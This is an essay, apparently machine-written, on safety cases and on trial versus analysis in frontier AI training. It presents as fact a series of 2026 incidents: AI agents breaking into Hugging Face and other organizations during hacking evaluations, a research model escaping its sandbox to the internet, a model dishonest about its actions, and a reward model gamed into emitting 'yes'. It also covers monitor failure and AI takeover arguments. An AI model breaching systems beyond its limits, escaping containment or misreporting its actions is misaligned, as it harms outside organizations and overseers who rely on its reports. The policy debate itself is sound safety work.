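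Anthropic later said it had found evidence that its own models breached real systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes the evaluations as misconfigured.

The general danger was foreseeable without running these tests. OpenAI's examination rewarded correct answers and required skill at breaking into computers, so the agents had a reason and the means to look for answers outside it. A hazard analyst would have asked what would stop them if the sandbox failed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models, a conclusion it could have reached before July. Misconfiguration is even easier to catch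 in advance, since a second person can check the settings before a run begins.

These hazards look more obvious in hindsight. A list of every possible hazard would have included this one, but its length would have made it hard to act on. Reasoning alone was also unlikely to reveal the particular bug or how readily the agents would use it.

OpenAI's existing *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, not just before release, once a model reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous capability. But developers usually measure a model's hacking ability by letting it hack something, and strict safeguards that start only after the measurement cannot protect anyone from the measurement itself. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that a model called Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, weeks after other agents had broken into Hugging Face.

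Later events support the case for experiment. OpenAI had tightened its network restrictions by mid-August, but in September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, revealing a flaw in the plan to contain such models. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of the rebuilt environment, and they found vulnerabilities that its engineers had not known about. One was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Its maintainers had corrected the underlying error in February without realizing that it was a security problem, and had not released the corrected version.

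By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. It had been reviewing its models' activity since July, so it probably found many of these incidents only by looking back. If so, those incidents failed the first condition for safe trial and error as well as the second.

### Safety arguments before training

OpenAI's first response combined analysis with limited experiments. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested models and safeguards at a smaller scale. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company assessed paused workloads individually before allowing them to resume. In September Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote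 in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement-learning run on the most advanced models. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough in a stated setting. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new kinds of complexity emerge as models become more capable.

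Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using them in decisions to develop an AI system as well as to release it, and counted training as part of development. Researchers at Anthropic have written that a mathematical guarantee of safety in the real world is probably infeasible. They wanted a clear argument that others could check, ideally one that put an upper bound on the probability that training or deploying a system would cause a catastrophe.

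Some of OpenAI's guidelines call for reasoning before a run. Those listed in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* include written dissents, a full account of the remaining risks, and "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that the run has gone badly and work out why. They also include approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

Other guidelines call for measurement or try to limit the damage. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should track how often models recognize tests, and set thresholds above which work cannot proceed. Developers should also keep records that nobody can alter and have a monitoring system that can pause a run automatically. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, and staff then had another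 30 minutes to determine whether it was a false alarm. An agent could do a lot in that hour, so an automatic pause would make it easier to limit the damage.

The guidelines also recommend letting partly trained models attack the sandbox, but only "subject to a safety analysis". This is a sensible way to combine analysis and experiment. An agent that breaks out during such a test may reach the live internet, so researchers have to analyze the risks first. They can then use the test results to correct their analysis.

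OpenAI's systems fit the design claim, since they use general methods and enormous amounts of compute. But its guidelines require analysis before experiment, which the run-first rule forbids. Such guidelines are easy to publish, especially after an embarrassing incident, but OpenAI also delayed research while it rebuilt its systems, and it accepted monitoring that it estimated added about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken.

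It is less clear how rigorous the arguments are in practice. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, three days after it published the guidelines and while it was still working on a framework for them. Any argument it relied on then was probably much less rigorous than the safety cases used in aviation. By 18 November it was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. A model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. Research models train without access to the live internet.

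Around the end of November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that every company follow a similar rule. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a report in Greek, companies would have to show they have adequate safeguards before a model passes a set level of capability. Altman and Brockman would set those levels partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' perplexity scores are hard to compare and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the levels.

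### Whether anyone can make the argument

The most serious objection is that nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for a dangerously capable model. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) expects that judgements will be unprincipled and pressure to continue will be strong, so companies will keep taking the same risks with a stamp of approval. He also objects to rules that block only deployment, because someone could steal a model or the recipe for it before then. OpenAI's training guidelines apply earlier than such rules, but they don't resolve his main objection.

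Westover also worries that such rules would give a company a reason not to run a model on tasks where it might misbehave, including hacking tests, and that people would then know less about what models can do. This is a fair reason to doubt that more analysis always makes research safer. He still wants immediate limits, such as a ban on using AI models less than six months old for AI research, while people develop a science of risk assessment.

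Safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system they are responsible for, and then argue that it is safe under stated conditions of use. Long (2026) says in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that for an advanced AI system, these steps immediately raise open scientific questions about how intelligent agents work. The Hugging Face incident is a simple example, in which the examination's designers had put other companies' computers outside the boundary, but the agents found a way across it.

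OpenAI uses several layers of safeguards because it is uncertain about any one of them. If a sandbox fails once in a thousand runs and monitoring misses one escape in a thousand, both will fail only once in a million runs, provided the failures are independent. But if the skill that lets an agent escape also lets it disable the monitor in one escape out of ten, both will fail once in ten thousand runs, a hundred times as often. Butler and Finelli found the same flaw in a plan to make software reliable by having separate teams write several versions of it. Experiments could not confirm that the versions failed independently, because joint failures would be too rare to measure.

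Mowshowitz wants companies to record an incident whenever a model intends or attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. This would help with rare failures because attempts are more common than successes, so researchers would have more to learn from before anyone was hurt. He calls OpenAI's guidelines a good list to aim for, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

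### The first high-stakes attempt

Nate Soares goes further in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. He argues that safe experiments cannot settle the most important question about a very powerful AI system, which is what it will do once it could overpower the people who control it:

1. Before that point, people can test the system only while they are still able to stop it.
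2. Having a real opportunity to seize power is a different situation from any such test, and the system may behave differently in it.
3. A theory of how the system thinks could connect the two situations, by predicting what it would do or by helping people build a more realistic test.
4. The theory's first full test comes when the opportunity is real, and a failure then may be impossible to reverse.

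People will have to rely on some theory working the first time. Soares gives the analogy of making a man called Bob the mock dictator of a town to see whether he would abuse power over a country. Bob knows the townspeople can still beat him up or refuse him the job, so his good behaviour proves little about what he would do with an army.

A long record of successful predictions doesn't remove the problem. Newton's mechanics worked extremely well for centuries, but anyone who used it to send a spacecraft to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would miss. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury.

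The commenter who compared AI engineers to the Wright brothers also used aviation to answer this argument. In the commenter's account, the Wrights built better gliders, guided by their own measurements, and solved steering quickly once a glider flew well enough to be worth steering. So although people sometimes say that the Wrights solved steering before they tried to build a powerful aeroplane, a rule against improving aeroplanes until someone had a theory of steering would have prevented the work that led to the solution.

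This is a good reply to anyone who wants theory to come first and experiment later, but it is weaker against Soares, because gliders met the conditions for safe trial and error fairly well. A crash was obvious and endangered only the pilot. Air also flows over a wing the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, so the measurements carried over to powered flight. Bob's behavior does depend on the test, because he behaves well knowing that his power isn't real.

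The central question is how abruptly AI systems would go from being tested to having real power. If they gain power gradually, each stage can be a test of the next, and people can correct their theories along the way. The break-ins of 2026 give this view some support, since agents with a real opportunity to misbehave did so in ways that people could detect and respond to. But Soares is concerned with systems that could prevent people from responding, which those agents could not do.

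The same commenter's work shows how a small, harmless failure can be useful. The commenter trained a language model by having a second model answer yes-or-no questions about the first one's writing. The second model was more likely to answer "yes" if the text contained the word "yes", so the first model learned to agree, then to agree in every sentence, and finally to write nothing but "yes". The usual remedy is to stop training before that happens. The commenter thinks this is a bad remedy, because the trained model has already started to move in the wrong direction, and a more capable one could do harm before anyone stopped it. The commenter found the fault by experiment but rejected the remedy by working out what it would do in a system that nobody had yet built.
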